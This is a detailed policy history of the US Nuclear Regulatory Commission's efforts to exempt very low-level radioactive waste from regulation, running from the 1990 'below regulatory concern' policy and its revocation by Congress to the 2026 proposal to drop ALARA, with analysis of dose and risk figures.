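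States and towns had also begun to legislate. The trade newsletter *Inside NRC* covered their efforts in a June 1990 article, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) filed with a letter to a Massachusetts town. Maine, Minnesota and Iowa had passed laws to keep exempted waste out of ordinary disposal sites, and Vermont's governor was expected to sign a similar bill. Pennsylvania also enacted a ban, according to Geer. Towns, cities and counties in California, Ohio, New York, Massachusetts and Michigan had adopted their own. In May the NRC's director of state programs, Carlton Kammerer, had told the commissioners to expect more of these laws, "particularly once it adopts a final policy". The commissioners still approved the policy, in a vote that officials described as "four and a half to a half" because at least one commissioner had doubts.

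The companies that stood to save money were cautious too. In September 1989 a nuclear industry group drafted a press release announcing a petition to exempt reactor waste. By June 1990 the NRC had not received the petition, and *Inside NRC* attributed this to fear of bad publicity.

### The summer of 1990

Anti-nuclear groups responded to Carr's announcement on 27 June by calling on Congress to seek the removal of all five commissioners, the Roanoke Times reported. On 10 July George Mitchell of Maine, the Senate majority leader, said in a speech that the policy "should not be allowed to stand". He also opposed letting the NRC override states that wanted stricter protection for their residents.

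Miller, a California Democrat and a senior member of the House Interior Committee, held a hearing on 26 July. A week later he told the House that he "could find no plausible explanation or rationale" for the policy. He said documents obtained by his office showed that the commissioners had overridden their own experts. His staff's chronology supports this only in part. The NRC staff had preferred 1 mrem in 1988, but by June 1989 they were formally recommending 10 mrem, which the commissioners adopted. The remaining disagreement was over collective dose, for which the NRC staff recommended 500 person-rem and the commissioners chose 1,000.

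Miller and Nick Rahall, a Democrat from West Virginia, had by then introduced separate bills to let states regulate the disposal of exempted waste. In a letter of 6 August, the U.S. House of Representatives (1990) asked Carr for the NRC's views. Miller's bill, H.R. 5505, would also have revoked the policy. Rahall's, H.R. 5446, would have let local governments regulate disposal too. In the Senate, Mitchell and three colleagues from both parties spoke on a bill, the Radiation Protection Act of 1990. *Partial response to FOIA request re info* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024), an index of agency records, lists the bill and their statements.

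Carr replied for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on 11 September that the House bills were unwise. They were also premature, he argued, because the policy exempted nothing until the agency wrote further rules, and states could take part in that process. He warned that states might withdraw existing exemptions that hospitals relied on, such as those for the excreta of patients treated with radioactive drugs, and that different rules in different states could confuse the public and obstruct trade.

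Curtiss broadly supported letting states regulate the waste, as he had when the NRC published the policy, but he would not have given local governments the same power. He also opposed revoking the policy. He wrote that unless Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC would probably keep granting exemptions without the framework that might have made them consistent. The Interior Committee took up Miller's bill that September and wrote a report to accompany it, but Congress did not revoke the policy for another two years.

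### Public meetings after the decision

The NRC asked for public comments on the policy on 23 July, almost three weeks after it took effect, and then held meetings around the country. At a hotel in Rosemont, Illinois, on 28 August, 34 people had signed up to speak, besides several local officials. Each had five minutes, and the room was booked until six o'clock (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1990).

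Carl Paperiello, a senior official in the NRC's regional office, presented the agency's case. He said that if the policy did not leave the public better protected overall, "we have no business allowing BRC exemptions". He asked the audience to imagine a company packing two kinds of waste, one clearly radioactive and the other so weakly radioactive that nobody could tell contamination from natural radioactivity. He argued that the public would be safer if the company concentrated on packing the first kind well. He thought it unreasonable to send material to a licensed radioactive waste site just because it came from a hospital or power plant, when it might be less radioactive than fertiliser.

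The example made sense, but it didn't tell the audience how much effort exemptions would save or what the NRC would do with the effort saved. Some of the risk information was also easy to misunderstand. Paperiello said that a dose of several millirem carried a theoretical lifetime risk of a few in a million. That was correct for one year's dose, but a person who received 5 mrem every year for 70 years would have a risk of about 1 in 5,700. Donald Cool, who headed the agency's radiation protection research branch, said that the dose criteria applied to the most exposed individual or small handful of people, but in the written policy they applied to the average dose in the most exposed group.

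Paperiello expected the commissioners to consider the public's concerns before approving any particular exemption, but he did not offer to reopen the policy. Another meeting followed in Atlanta on 20 September. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Partial response to FOIA request for documents* (2024) lists a complaint that the hotel's security staff were unprofessional and threatening at the meeting. It also lists local resolutions and petitions against the policy.

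### The moratorium and the lawsuit

In February 1991 the NRC began what it called a consensus-building process on waste disposal, and promised not to act on petitions to exempt waste while the talks continued. In July it suspended the whole 1990 policy and widened the talks. It told a federal court that it aimed to finish them by December 1992, but it abandoned them in December 1991 because it could not persuade all the affected groups to take part, and it extended the suspension indefinitely. The NRC's 1993 press release, *NRC Withdraws Below Regulatory Concern Policy Statements*, gives these dates but doesn't name the groups that stayed away.

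The court was hearing a case brought by Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, with 28 other organisations and the state of Maine. Federal agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, but they may issue general statements of policy without these steps. The challengers argued that the NRC's policy was really a binding rule and that the agency had skipped them. They also wanted an environmental impact statement. New York, California, Connecticut, Florida and New Mexico filed a joint brief asking the court to declare that the policy did not override state law.

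The D.C. Circuit heard the case in April 1991 and decided it on 2 August. Judge Stephen Williams's opinion (1991), in *Public Citizen, Inc., et al., Petitioners, v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, depended on whether the NRC intended the policy to bind it. Some passages in the policy suggested that it did. For instance, the policy "establishes a baseline level of risk" below which further regulation is unwarranted, and the NRC flatly stated that it would not consider whether a practice had a net social benefit. Other passages described the policy as a guide for later decisions and left the NRC free to refuse exemptions, such as for children's products.

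Williams concluded that only the NRC's behaviour could settle the question. Since the agency had not yet applied the policy to any exemption, the court denied the petition as premature. It did not decide whether 10 mrem was reasonable, whether the NRC had exceeded its powers or whether states could set stricter rules. The challengers could still sue later, and Williams suggested that the general policy might even help them demand an environmental review of all the exemptions together.

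The NRC therefore won the case, a month after it had suspended the policy. But to avoid the procedural requirements, it had to argue that it had not yet decided anything, when companies wanted a threshold that gave them certainty. The court also noted that the agency appeared to admit it had not fully followed the procedures for making a rule, so it would probably have struck the policy down if it had found it binding.

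### What Congress revoked and what it left

In 1992 both houses of Congress passed large energy bills, and a committee met to reconcile them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1992) wrote to senators on 4 August, asking them to drop a provision that would let states set their own standards for very low levels of radioactivity. Kenneth Rogers, the acting chairman, argued that conflicting state standards could reduce public safety and interfere with trade in consumer products.

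Congress enacted the provision anyway. The Energy Policy Act, which became law on 24 October 1992, revoked the 1986 and 1990 policy statements. It also added a section (42 U.S.C. 2023) to the Atomic Energy Act. If the NRC exempts waste from regulation after that date, states may still regulate its disposal or off-site incineration because of its radiation.

The new section was narrower than the 1990 bills. As Curtiss had wanted, it gave the power to states but not to towns or counties. Because it covered only future exemptions, it did not threaten the existing ones that hospitals used. It gave states no new power over consumer products, recycled metal or the clean-up of closed plants, which the 1990 policy had also covered.

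Congress removed the NRC's published dose figure but set no limit on the dose from an exemption. It left the agency free to exempt radioactive materials under the Atomic Energy Act and did not repeal the 1985 instruction to consider petitions for exempting waste. When the NRC formally withdrew the two policy statements on 18 August 1993, it said it would keep deciding individual requests under the criteria it had used before 1990. It also dropped the general rule on waste that it had been considering since December 1986. Exemptions continued without a common standard, as Curtiss had predicted.

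### The size of the risk

Opponents often described the policy as a large threat to health. The NRC had said in 1988 that people care little about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and Public Citizen's energy project multiplied that risk by the US population to get 2,500 deaths. The arithmetic was right, but the NRC then estimated that the proposed dose criterion carried only a fifth of that risk, and few practices would expose everyone in the country. The final policy would have limited a practice to an estimated 0.5 deaths a year, not counting any deaths from the very small doses that applicants could leave out of the calculation.

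The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution's *"Below Regulatory Concern" Hoax* (1990), a comment sent to the NRC that September, took the agency's own lifetime risk estimate of about 4 in 10,000 to mean that four of every 10,000 people exposed were certain to die. It compared the policy to mass murder in which the killer does not know the victims. LNT predicts only an average, so four deaths were not certain, but the coalition was right that the policy could cause some. A practice at the collective limit could give 100,000 people 10 mrem a year. Over 70 years, the NRC's estimate implies about 35 fatal cancers from that exposure.

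Miller made a stronger point in a Los Angeles Times column on 6 August, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept with Carr's reply. The NRC had compared its dose limits with natural radiation, but natural radiation can also do a great deal of harm, since radon alone caused up to 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States. The EPA had made a similar argument in December 1989, when it rejected natural radiation as a benchmark for its air pollution limits because many natural risks are relatively high.

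The policy's effects would have been small by comparison, since the radon figure is 40,000 times the estimated toll of one practice at the collective limit. Miller's claim that some people's exposure could rise by as much as 25% depended on their receiving the full 100 mrem allowed from all sources, ten times the criterion for a single practice.

Congress left the exemption for thorium gas mantles in place, although Carr had put their collective dose at more than eight times the new limit. The size of the risk is therefore unlikely to explain the policy's defeat by itself.

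### The name and the destinations

Campaigners called the policy "linguistic detoxification", accusing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of relabeling hazardous waste as safe. In June 1990 the NRC complained about the phrase to officials in Lincoln, Massachusetts, which wanted Congress to repeal the 1985 provision. The agency said the law allowed it to exempt only waste that did not need regulation to protect the public. The New England coalition mocked the policy's name, remarking that non-fatal cancers were apparently beneath the NRC's regulatory concern.

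A better name would probably not have saved the policy. The 1988 proposal had a drier title, "Exemptions from Regulatory Control", and the EPA still condemned it. Most of the state laws against exempted waste also came before the NRC went back to the name "below regulatory concern" for the final policy.

Where the material might end up seems to have mattered more. Miller warned that almost any landfill in the country could become an unregulated dump for radioactive waste. Carr replied that household rubbish was already slightly radioactive, so the question was how much radioactivity to allow before requiring controls. He said fears of abuse were unfounded because the NRC would require records, inspect licensees and punish violations.

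Internal documents made this less reassuring. In December 1989 NRC staff prepared answers to questions the public might ask, and Miller's office later published extracts. The staff expected that no agency would have to monitor landfills that took exempt waste. They thought most exempt products would need no label, and that even radioactive cosmetics could qualify for exemption if they met the dose criteria and other conditions. The NRC could still carry out the inspections Carr had promised by checking waste before it left a licensed plant. But if a plant sent the wrong waste, the landfill's operator might have no way of finding out. Miller feared that dishonest companies would use this to get rid of far more dangerous material.

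### Savings, benefits and consent

According to Miller, supporters expected the policy to save the nuclear industry up to $35 million a year in disposal costs. *Inside NRC* counted 114 licensed plants, so the saving would have been at most about $300,000 a year per plant. That is a modest amount for a nuclear plant, which helps explain why companies were unwilling to face a public fight over a petition. The federal government had more money at stake. In May 1989 Leo Duffy, an Energy Department official, told Congress that the department hoped to cut the cost of cleaning up its weapons sites from estimates as high as $50 billion to nearer $12 billion. He said that a decision on how clean was clean enough would make a significant difference.

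Carr acknowledged that industry might save money but said the main purpose was to put the resources of regulators and companies where they would protect people best. He also argued that exemptions had benefits. If the NRC had regulated every smoke detector, few people would have bought them and many would have died in fires. This was a good defence of exempting smoke detectors but not landfill waste, where people living nearby would bear the risk and most of the savings would go to someone else. The NRC had also weakened its position by refusing to consider net social benefit. Miller could point out that the public accepts medical X-rays because they save lives, and ask what the public would get in return for accepting exempt waste.

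The New England coalition objected to the claim that the public already accepted comparable risks. It asked whether the NRC had surveyed anyone about moving to Denver or living in a brick house. It added that, by the same reasoning, a health agency would have had to call smoking safe while smoking was widely accepted. This was perhaps the coalition's best argument, because the 10 mrem criterion depended on the claim about accepted risks.

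The NRC could partly answer the charge that it had acted without public consent. It had held a public meeting and taken comments on the 1988 proposal, and it promised to do the same for each exemption. But it did not publish its 1,000 person-rem limit for comment before adopting it. By the time people spoke in Rosemont and Atlanta, they could influence how the agency used the policy but had little chance of changing its numerical limits.

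### State power and distrust

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, was the most consistent complaint. Mitchell raised it in July 1990, both House bills addressed it, five states challenged it in court, and Congress finally legislated on it. It also affected people who might otherwise have ignored the subject, because the threshold could have stopped states, and not just the NRC, from demanding further protection. The New England coalition noted that the NRC's claim to the power to overrule states and towns contradicted its promise to leave questions of social value to "affected elements of society".

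Carr told Congress that the policy took no authority from anyone. Under the Atomic Energy Act, states without an NRC agreement already had almost no power to regulate such waste as a radiation hazard. Of the five states with bans, only Iowa had an agreement in 1990. If Carr was right, the other four bans may have been invalid from the start, at least where they were based on radiation hazards. His argument had legal force, but it implied that the states had even less control than they thought.

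The commissioners could have answered this objection in 1990 by accepting Curtiss's proposal to let states decide about waste. That would have kept uniform standards for products and clean-up, and it might have separated state governments from campaigners who opposed any exemption. The majority instead defended preemption until August 1992, and lost the argument over waste along with the rest of the policy.

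Many opponents also distrusted the agency. Miller began his column by comparing the policy with the deregulation of savings and loan associations, many of which had recently collapsed. The New England coalition suspected, from twenty years of dealing with the NRC, that the agency put industry's profits first. Carr pointed to the agency's record of writing and enforcing tough rules. But at a commission meeting in July 1989 he had said that he did not "necessarily believe that a little radiation is harmful because I live in it". Critics could contrast this remark with the policy's reliance on LNT.

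Campaigners later credited the policy's defeat mostly to public opposition. The anti-nuclear group NIRS (2005) recalled that there was widespread protest, press coverage and state laws before Congress intervened. This account fits the order of events, but the energy bill was so large that its passage is weak evidence of how individual members weighed each objection.

The NRC used a different procedure for its next decision on slightly radioactive material. In early 1993, before proposing a standard for how clean a closed nuclear site should be, it invited companies, officials and activists to discuss the question at regional meetings, including one in Dallas that March. The Texas Observer (1993) reported that some critics suspected the agency was holding the meetings because of public anger over its earlier policy.

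## Later American attempts: site clean-up, scrap metal and very low-level waste

The 1990 policy had offered one set of criteria for closed sites, consumer products, landfill waste and recycled metal. After its defeat, the NRC dealt with most of these subjects separately. It adopted a rule for closed sites in 1997, and that rule was still in federal regulations in July 2026. The agency shelved a rule for scrap metal and other solid materials in 2005 and withdrew a proposal on very low-level waste in 2020. Throughout this period, it kept approving individual disposals of slightly radioactive waste.

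### Closed nuclear sites

Seven weeks after Congress revoked the policy, the NRC announced its 1993 workshops on closed sites. *The NRC weighs public input on plant cleanup standards* (1993) describes them as a response to the setback in Congress. Each workshop had 15 to 20 invited participants, with neutral facilitators from a nonprofit organisation. Other members of the public could comment at set times.

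In their discussion paper, the staff asked whether the NRC should set a limit on risk, set a goal and get as close to it as practical, require the best available clean-up technology, or make owners return a site to its original condition. They did not propose a dose. The agency did not intend the workshops to produce a consensus, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Initiates Enhanced Participatory Rulemaking on Criteria for Site Cleanup and Decommissioning* (1992).

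In August 1994 the NRC proposed a limit of 15 mrem a year and required doses to be as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). The EPA supported that limit. Most other commenters thought it too strict, and many suggested limits between 25 and 100 mrem. The final rule, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Radiological Criteria for License Termination* (1997), raised the limit to 25 mrem. An owner could release a site for any use if the average person in the most exposed group would receive no more than that and doses were ALARA.

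The NRC started from the 100 mrem limit for members of the public. It reasoned that people may receive radiation from several sources, so each source should use up only part of that limit. The agency's advisory committee pointed out that 15 mrem is about one-seventh of the limit, which would make sense only if someone received the full amount from seven sources at once. The committee thought three or four sources more realistic. The NRC added that its models assumed a person who lived and farmed on the site full time, and that such a person could hardly also be among the most exposed people at another site. This is a good argument for land, but it would not work for consumer products or recycled metal, since one person can own many such items.

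The NRC also considered cost. It found that digging up soil to get below 25 mrem was rarely worth the expense, and that hauling more soil away would cause more deaths in traffic accidents. Costs can rise steeply as the dose limit is lowered. *Radiation Standards* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, cites an Energy Department estimate that cleaning plutonium-contaminated land in Nevada to 100 mrem a year would cost $35 million. Reaching 25 mrem would cost over three times as much, 15 mrem over six times and 5 mrem over 28 times.

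The NRC estimated the lifetime risk of fatal cancer at 25 mrem a year as 3.8 in 10,000. That is almost the same as the 3.5 in 10,000 it had given for 10 mrem in 1990, although the estimated risk per rem had not changed. The difference is that the 1990 figure assumed 70 years of exposure and the 1997 figure assumed 30, on the grounds that few people live or work in one place for longer. Over 70 years the risk from 25 mrem would be

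70 × 0.025 rem × 5 in 10,000 = 8.75 in 10,000,

which GAO rounded to 1 in 1,000.

The shorter period is defensible for many sites because much of the contamination decays quickly. Cobalt-60, a common contaminant at reactors, has a half-life of 5.3 years. If a new resident's dose started at 25 mrem a year and came only from cobalt-60, they would receive about 190 mrem over a lifetime at the site, and the risk would be about 1 in 10,000. Plutonium and uranium decay far more slowly, so the annual dose at sites contaminated with them would barely fall in a lifetime.

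The EPA objected to the change from 15 to 25 mrem and wanted a separate requirement that groundwater meet drinking-water standards. Its own draft clean-up standard had included both the 15 mrem limit and the groundwater requirement, but the EPA withdrew the draft in 1996 after other agencies objected. In a May 1997 memo, the NRC's secretary, John Hoyle, recorded that the commissioners refused to add the groundwater requirement. They thought it would do little for public health and that the EPA's water limits relied on outdated models. GAO found that the EPA agreed the limits were out of date but wanted to protect groundwater as a resource in its own right.

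A staff paper by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) reported that, before the commissioners voted, the EPA had warned that it might reconsider its policy of keeping NRC sites off its national list of priority clean-ups. The EPA later raised doubts about the standards at closing plants in Maine and Connecticut. But the two agencies differed less in practice. The EPA's guidance to its own staff said that the NRC's dose limits were generally not protective enough to use as a basis for clean-up goals, yet it expected the vast majority of NRC sites to end up within its acceptable range of risk anyway. Clean-up methods are crude and tend to remove more than they must. Scraping a layer off contaminated concrete, for example, could leave doses ranging from half the limit to less than a tenth of it.

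The evidence suggests that the workshops were not the reason the rule survived. A committee of the National Research Council later concluded that the NRC had achieved a consensus by 1994 and then undermined it by raising the limit and dropping a requirement for community advisory boards at sites with restricted uses, without any extensive attempt to address the objections of environmental groups and the EPA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Outline Summary of the National Academies Study on Alternatives for Control* reports this criticism without disputing it.

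The rule probably lasted because it differed from the 1990 policy in other ways. Owners needed some standard for a clean site before they could end their licences. The contamination stayed in a known place, where few people would receive the full dose. The NRC also gave Agreement States some freedom to adapt the rule to local conditions. Maine imposed limits of 10 mrem and, for groundwater, 4 mrem, and the owner of the plant there said it could meet both.

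Owners still had to consider whether they could reasonably reduce doses that were already under the 25 mrem limit, whereas the 1990 policy would have ended that duty below 10 mrem. But the NRC expected its guidance to excuse owners from analysing whether to remove more soil once a site met the limit. For soil, then, 25 mrem came close to being a negligible-risk threshold, and it was looser than the one Congress had revoked.

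### Scrap metal and other solids

NRC rules limited the radioactivity in liquids and gases that licensees released, but set no general limit for solids. For equipment with surface contamination, the agency used a 1974 guide with limits based on what instruments could then detect. It had no specific standard for material contaminated all the way through. As a result, releases were handled inconsistently. The National Research Council found that reactor owners could release material only if they detected no radioactivity above background, while companies licensed to use radioactive materials could release some items with small detectable amounts.

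The NRC had already failed twice to replace case-by-case decisions on releasing material. In 1980 it published a risk assessment of scrap metal from uranium enrichment plants and other sources, but suspended the effort after a hostile public reaction. The second failure was the 1990 policy. In June 1999 the NRC tried again with a paper on whether to keep deciding case by case, update the guidance or write a rule. With a rule, it could allow any use of the material below a certain dose, allow only certain uses, or forbid the release of anything from areas where licensees handled radioactive material.

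Some national environmental and consumer groups boycotted the first public meetings because they doubted that the process would differ from those of 1990 and 1997, but they attended two later meetings. The agency received more than 800 letters, few of which supported a rule that would release material from control.

Critics also suspected that the NRC was providing cover for the Energy Department, which expected to dispose of about a million tonnes of metal over 25 years. The department had begun a large recycling project at Oak Ridge, its nuclear complex in Tennessee, without involving the public. In January 2000, after strong opposition, it stopped releasing metal that was contaminated all the way through. In July it also suspended the recycling of other scrap metal for unrestricted use.

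The NRC then asked the National Research Council for advice. In the preface to the resulting report, *The Disposition Dilemma* (2002), committee chairman Richard Magee wrote that the agency had failed to convince consumer and environmental groups that it could release such material safely, or some industry groups that release was desirable. Metal companies had little to gain. The committee estimated that all NRC licensees would produce up to 50,000 tonnes of metal a year, about 0.1% of the scrap steel available for recycling. Steelmakers could refuse it without running short, and accepting it might alarm their customers.

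The owners of nuclear plants had much more at stake, but mostly in the cost of disposal. The committee estimated that sending all the solid material from dismantled reactors to licensed radioactive waste sites would cost between $4.5 billion and $11.7 billion, compared with between $0.3 billion and $1 billion for ordinary or hazardous waste landfills. Reuse and recycling could therefore save at most about another $1 billion, plus any income from selling the scrap. More than 90% of the material was concrete. The NRC could have pursued most of the savings without proposing to put radioactive metal into consumer products, the use that people found most alarming.

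The committee considered a standard of 1 mrem a year, which European and international bodies had already adopted for releasing solid materials. It thought ALARA should not apply at or below such levels, so such a standard would have been a true negligible-risk threshold. The sensitivity of instruments limited how low the standard could be set. Of 40 important radioactive substances, surveyors in the field could detect 31 at concentrations corresponding to 1 mrem a year, but only 11 at 0.1 mrem.

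The committee judged that the NRC's main study of likely doses used the best method available, but the study ignored human error and exposure through several routes at once. Questions about a contractor's conflict of interest had also damaged the study's credibility. The committee warned that the NRC had to overcome serious distrust left by the 1990 policy and the 1997 rule before another public process was likely to succeed.

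At the same time, Magee saw no "strong, unified impetus for change", because the existing case-by-case approach seemed to be working. Public Citizen complained that the report avoided the question of whether it was responsible to disperse nuclear waste widely at all. The complaint was partly fair, because better dose estimates could not settle the matter for people who objected to any release of the material.

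The commissioners asked for a rule anyway, and in March 2005 the staff sent them a draft, *Proposed Rule* (2005). According to NIRS, it would have allowed companies to send material to ordinary landfills, use it in roadbeds and resell contaminated tools without a warning. Recycling into consumer products would have needed a further step. On 1 June all five commissioners voted against publishing the draft (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2005).

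Their secretary, Annette Vietti-Cook, explained in a one-paragraph memo that the agency had more urgent work, that the existing approach fully protected the public, and that reactors would close later than expected. The last reason was sound, because the National Research Council's committee had found that if most reactors obtained 20-year licence extensions, they would produce relatively little material before 2030. NIRS suspected that the commissioners also wanted to avoid a public row while they considered licences for new nuclear facilities. That is plausible, given the history, but NIRS offered no direct evidence.

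Mining and other industries concentrate natural radioactivity in their waste, some of it much more radioactive than the waste the NRC controls. The committee expected nearly 16 times as much of this material as of solids from dismantled reactors over 25 years, and federal agencies hardly regulated it. If dose alone determined what the government controlled, this material would have been a more obvious thing to regulate first.

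### Waste in ordinary landfills

Under the NRC's existing guidance, licensees could send waste only to licensed recipients unless the agency approved a particular disposal elsewhere. In March 2020 the agency proposed, in *Transfer of Very Low-Level Waste to Exempt Persons for Disposal*, that a landfill could obtain a standing exemption and then accept suitable waste from licensees without a separate review of each transfer. The NRC would consider an exemption if the cumulative dose stayed below 25 mrem a year. That was higher than the 10 mrem of 1990, but the landfill's operator would have to count all the exempt waste together.

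The proposal covered only "very low-level waste", a term that neither Congress nor the NRC had defined in law. The NRC described it as the least radioactive part of its lowest class of waste and said it could safely go to hazardous or municipal landfills. Examples in the fact sheet *NRC's Proposed Interpretative Rule on Transfer of Very Low-Level Waste* (2020) included soil, demolition debris and some incinerator ash. The description was circular, since it identified the waste suitable for landfills as waste that could safely go to landfills, so the dose limit would have had to determine which waste qualified.

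Two groups that led the opposition, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Committee to Bridge the Gap, used this omission to criticize the proposal. In PEER's *NRC Drops Plan to Deregulate Rad-waste Disposal* (2020), they claimed that landfills could have received virtually everything from a reactor except its spent fuel. That was far more than the NRC said it intended to allow, and the most radioactive parts of a reactor would have been hard to dispose of within the dose limit. But the groups were right that the proposal should have included a definition instead of relying on the agency's intentions.

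The NRC received about 200 individual comments and 15,000 form letters, the vast majority opposed, according to its withdrawal notice of December 2020. Many people asked why the NRC was reinterpreting an existing rule instead of proposing a new one through the full procedure. They also wanted environmental reviews and a chance to comment before a landfill received an exemption. The challengers in the 1991 lawsuit had made similar complaints about procedure.

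The board of the Organization of Agreement States and ten states also opposed the change. State agencies would have had to review and police most of the landfills, and most of the states that commented said their own restrictions would prevent them from carrying out the plan.

The NRC withdrew the proposal, saying that its main benefit, fewer approvals, would not justify the costs when the states did not support it and few companies were likely to use it. The agency did not concede that 25 mrem was unsafe. PEER called the nuclear industry the plan's only supporter, but *NRC Withdraws Unpopular Proposed VLLW Interpretive Rule* (2020), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, attributes the withdrawal to pressure from industry as well as from states and the public. The NRC's expectation that few companies would use the plan suggests that industry support was limited at best.

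The states' part in this defeat reflects a problem the NRC never solved, which was how much authority over waste to leave to them. In 1990 it claimed the power to overrule states, and that claim helped turn Congress against the policy. In 2020 it left the decision to Agreement States, but the exemption was of little use without their cooperation.

### Approvals case by case

The NRC continued to approve disposals case by case under section 20.2002 of its regulations. A licensee that wants to send particular waste to an unlicensed landfill describes the proposed disposal and asks the NRC to approve it. If the landfill is under the NRC's jurisdiction, the agency also exempts the landfill from needing a licence for that waste. In an Agreement State, the state decides whether the landfill may accept the waste.

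In 2002, the NRC had no specific standard for material contaminated throughout its volume, so reviewers had to judge what was acceptable in each case. The National Research Council's committee found this approach flexible but warned that outdated, incomplete guidance might lead to inconsistent decisions.

These decisions attracted less attention than a general threshold. NIRS wrote in 2005 that the procedure required no public notice or comment, and that NRC staff had quietly approved sending waste from closed reactors in Connecticut and Massachusetts to unlicensed sites in Idaho and Texas. The shipments were called off, at least for a time, after the public and state officials objected. The public evidently liked individual exemptions no better than general ones once it heard about them.

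Individual approval can reduce the total risk from waste disposal, although any given load poses the same risk to a neighbour whether a national rule or a letter to one company allowed it. A reviewer examines the waste and the landfill before anything moves, and the effort of applying discourages some companies. The 2020 proposal would have removed this review.

The drawback is that nobody may know the total. The NRC told the National Research Council's committee that it had no database of the solid material licensees had released. Without one, it is hard to check the committee's view that the practice had been satisfactory since 1974, or to find out whether some people were receiving doses from several approved releases. In its 1990 policy, the NRC had at least set a collective dose limit for each practice and promised to monitor combined doses. A public list of approvals, with an estimated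 dose for each, would have allowed similar checks without a general threshold, but it would also have made every approval easier to oppose.

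## The proposal to drop the duty to reduce small radiation doses

In July 2026 the NRC proposed the largest change to its radiation rules since 1991. The proposal would keep the general dose limits but delete the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Comments closed on 31 August. The final rule was planned for 31 December, according to a July timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). In October the NRC published a separate rule that would let people hold larger amounts of some radioactive materials without a licence.

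### The executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Section 5(b) required the agency to "reconsider reliance" on the linear no-threshold model (LNT) and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the order said that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", and gave the example that nuclear plants must protect people against radiation below natural levels.

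The example is more reasonable than it sounds. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, an extra dose adds the same risk whatever the natural level, and a plant can control its own releases far more easily than anyone can control natural radiation.

The Energy Department made a similar change to its own regulations in 2025, before the NRC acted and without a public rulemaking, according to Zhang. Those regulations cover the department's reactors and some that contractors run for it, but not the NRC's licensees. In July 2025, the department's Idaho National Laboratory published a report that recommended higher dose limits for workers and the public. The higher public limit was meant partly to make people more willing to accept radiation, but the reaction to the 1990 policy gives little reason to expect that effect.

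The NRC had begun to drop ALARA before July 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the agency left the term out of its March 2026 rule for advanced reactors, although an earlier draft would have required operators to keep public doses from their releases as low as reasonably achievable.

### LNT and the public limit

In the proposed rule, the NRC declined to adopt a safe dose. It already has limits for effects such as skin damage, which do not occur below a certain dose. A similar limit for cancer would require evidence of a dose that causes none, and the NRC found no scientific consensus that such a dose exists. It cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. A worker limit based on such a threshold could therefore have been stricter than the existing one.

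The agency also found no alternative to LNT that was ready for use in regulation. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, think this makes the proposal easier to defend in court, because the NRC reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since. Most of the new evidence supports LNT. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), two large ongoing studies of radiation workers have found a linear relationship between dose and some cancers, even at low doses.

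The public limit would remain 100 mrem a year. In a press release, the NRC (2026) quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh: "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". That is true of the general limits, but the proposal would make exceptions easier. Licensees can already ask to expose members of the public to as much as 500 mrem a year. The NRC would remove that ceiling but still judge each request. It would also require a report of a dose above 100 mrem in a year only if the person's total over five years exceeded 500 mrem. A neighbour who received 400 mrem in one year and 20 mrem in each of the other four would have a total of 480 mrem, which is below that threshold.

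### The case against ALARA

In 2021 the NRC explained that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. In the proposed rule, the NRC stands by that description but argues that, in practice, licensees have come to feel they must use any available means of reducing a dose, "without a reasonable stopping point". The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has made the same complaint and says that minimizing doses can do more harm than good.

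As evidence, the NRC points out that companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that they generally spend far more than its benchmark of $5,200 per person-rem (in 2014 dollars). At a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, that benchmark equals about $10 million per death avoided.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies choose those spending levels themselves. They may fear inspectors, as the NRC suggests, but they may also want to reassure workers and neighbours. If they spend to reassure people, deleting ALARA would change little. No current licensee would have to alter its programme, and National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) notes that ALARA may also be written into a company's procedures, licence conditions and contracts.

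Licensees would follow a "graded approach to dose management" instead of ALARA, taking stronger precautions as doses pass set levels. The main levels for workers already exist. Employers must train people likely to receive more than 100 mrem a year and monitor those likely to receive more than 500 mrem.

However, the purpose of the precautions would change. ALARA is meant to lower the risk of cancer, whereas the graded approach is meant only to keep everyone within the limit. The NRC now holds that reducing public doses below 100 mrem a year is not in itself necessary for safety. But by its own estimate, a lifetime at that dose adds a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 290. Since the NRC has kept LNT, which assumes that every dose adds some risk, it must consider this risk acceptable, which is a policy judgement.

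### What the 25 mrem figure does

The figure of 25 mrem a year appears in several places in the proposal, with different effects.

| What it applies to | Where it appears | Below 25 mrem | Above 25 mrem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public doses in general | Preamble, describing future guidance | Licensee need not analyse further reductions | Licensee compares the cost of reductions with their benefit |
| Air emissions, except from power reactors | Text of the rule | No report of an excess | Licensee reports the excess and corrects it promptly |
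| Releases from a power reactor (optional standard) | Text of the rule | Licensee keeps annual records for inspectors | Licensee also sends annual reports to the NRC |
| Closed sites | Existing rule, with new wording | Owner may release the site if further clean-up would not be justified | Owner may not release it for unrestricted use |

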